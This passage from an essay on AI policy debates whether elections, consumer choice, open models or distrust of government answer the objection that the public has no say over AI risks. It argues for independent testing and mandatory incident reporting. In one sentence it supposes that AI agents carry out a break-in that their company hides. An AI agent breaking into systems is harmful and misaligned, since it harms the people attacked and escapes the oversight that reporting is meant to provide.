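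Accelerationists can answer the accountability objection by pointing out that voters elected Trump in 2024 after his party promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and that he then repealed it. If Americans dislike the result, they can elect somebody else, and a government can ignore a poll and still be democratic.

This is a good reply, because an elected government can decide to leave something alone, and self-regulation that it permits and can end is more accountable than self-regulation that nobody can end. But accelerationists who give this reply must also accept the decisions of other elected governments, including those of California, New York and Illinois. That is hard to reconcile with an attempt to override those states' laws after the Senate had refused to do so.

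The absence of a law is also not always a choice, because a federal law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. A majority could therefore want a safety law for years without getting one. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. The new Congress may agree with them, but it will still face the same president and Senate rules.

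To judge a hands-off policy, voters also need to know what the companies are doing. If a company hides a break-in by its agents, nobody can hold the government responsible for having trusted it. So even someone who accepts this reply has a reason to favor mandatory reporting of serious incidents and test results. In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents supported making companies publish their safety tests.

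### "Consumers choose every day"

According to Pew, about half of American adults use chatbots. Any of them can stop, which Andreessen would call a more direct kind of accountability than an election every two years. This accountability works reasonably well for quality, price and embarrassing mistakes that users can see.

Consumer pressure works badly for risks that affect everyone. The half of Americans who don't use chatbots can't boycott them, but they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone. A user who is worried about OpenAI can switch to Google, but can't buy a lower overall risk from any company. If 60% of people refused to buy from a company, the other 40% could keep it very profitable, whereas 60% of voters can usually change the government. Businesses also buy far more AI than any individual does, so the customers with the most influence are other companies.

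### "Open models spread power"

LeCun's case for open models is partly about accountability. People who can run and modify a model themselves do not have to accept whatever one company decides, which is a real gain in freedom. A newspaper in Senegal with its own copy of a model does not have to worry that an American company will change the views expressed in the model's answers or cut off its access.

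But open models give people control only over their own copies, and the accountability objection is about what other people do. Being able to download a model does little for someone whose hospital is attacked with it. A company that publishes a model's weights also makes that decision for everyone and cannot reverse it. Open models therefore answer the fear that a few companies will control information, but they do little about the complaint that outsiders have no say over the danger.

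### "The state is the greater threat to liberty"

Verdon and Andreessen's more serious reply is that governments are more dangerous than companies. A government can tax people, imprison them and send them to war. It could use control over AI to spy on its critics or to decide what models may output, as China's does. Agency officials are also hard to hold to account. Voters do not elect them, few people know their names, and they may later work for the companies they regulate. Voters could not have known, for example, that the Federal Aviation Administration was relying too heavily on Boeing.

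Americans share some of this distrust. In a June survey by Gallup (2026), only 9% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, compared with 20% for large technology companies and 27% for the presidency. Anyone who wants the public to decide about AI has to admit that the public has little confidence in the institution that would write the law.

The reply is strongest against a government that owns the leading models or decides in secret who may use them. That is a fair worry after June 2026, when the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The reply is weaker against an agency with narrow powers. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and defend it in court if somebody sues, and since 2024 courts have not had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. A company has no such obligations to the public when it changes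 its safety framework.

Verdon's greatest fear is an alliance between companies and the state, and companies are more likely to form one privately when no law defines what officials may ask of them. A legislature can divide the power instead of giving it all to either side, by letting independent experts test models, an agency set the standards and a judge review any decision to block a release. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to test its own.

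Agencies can still fail under such a system, but elected representatives have more ways to correct an agency than a company. After the midterms, the Democratic senator Ed Markey said technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas Congress was going to print (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). A committee can also summon the head of an agency, and if Congress dislikes the answers, it can cut the agency's budget or narrow its powers. Congress can question Altman or Amodei, but it cannot make either of them delay a model without passing a law.
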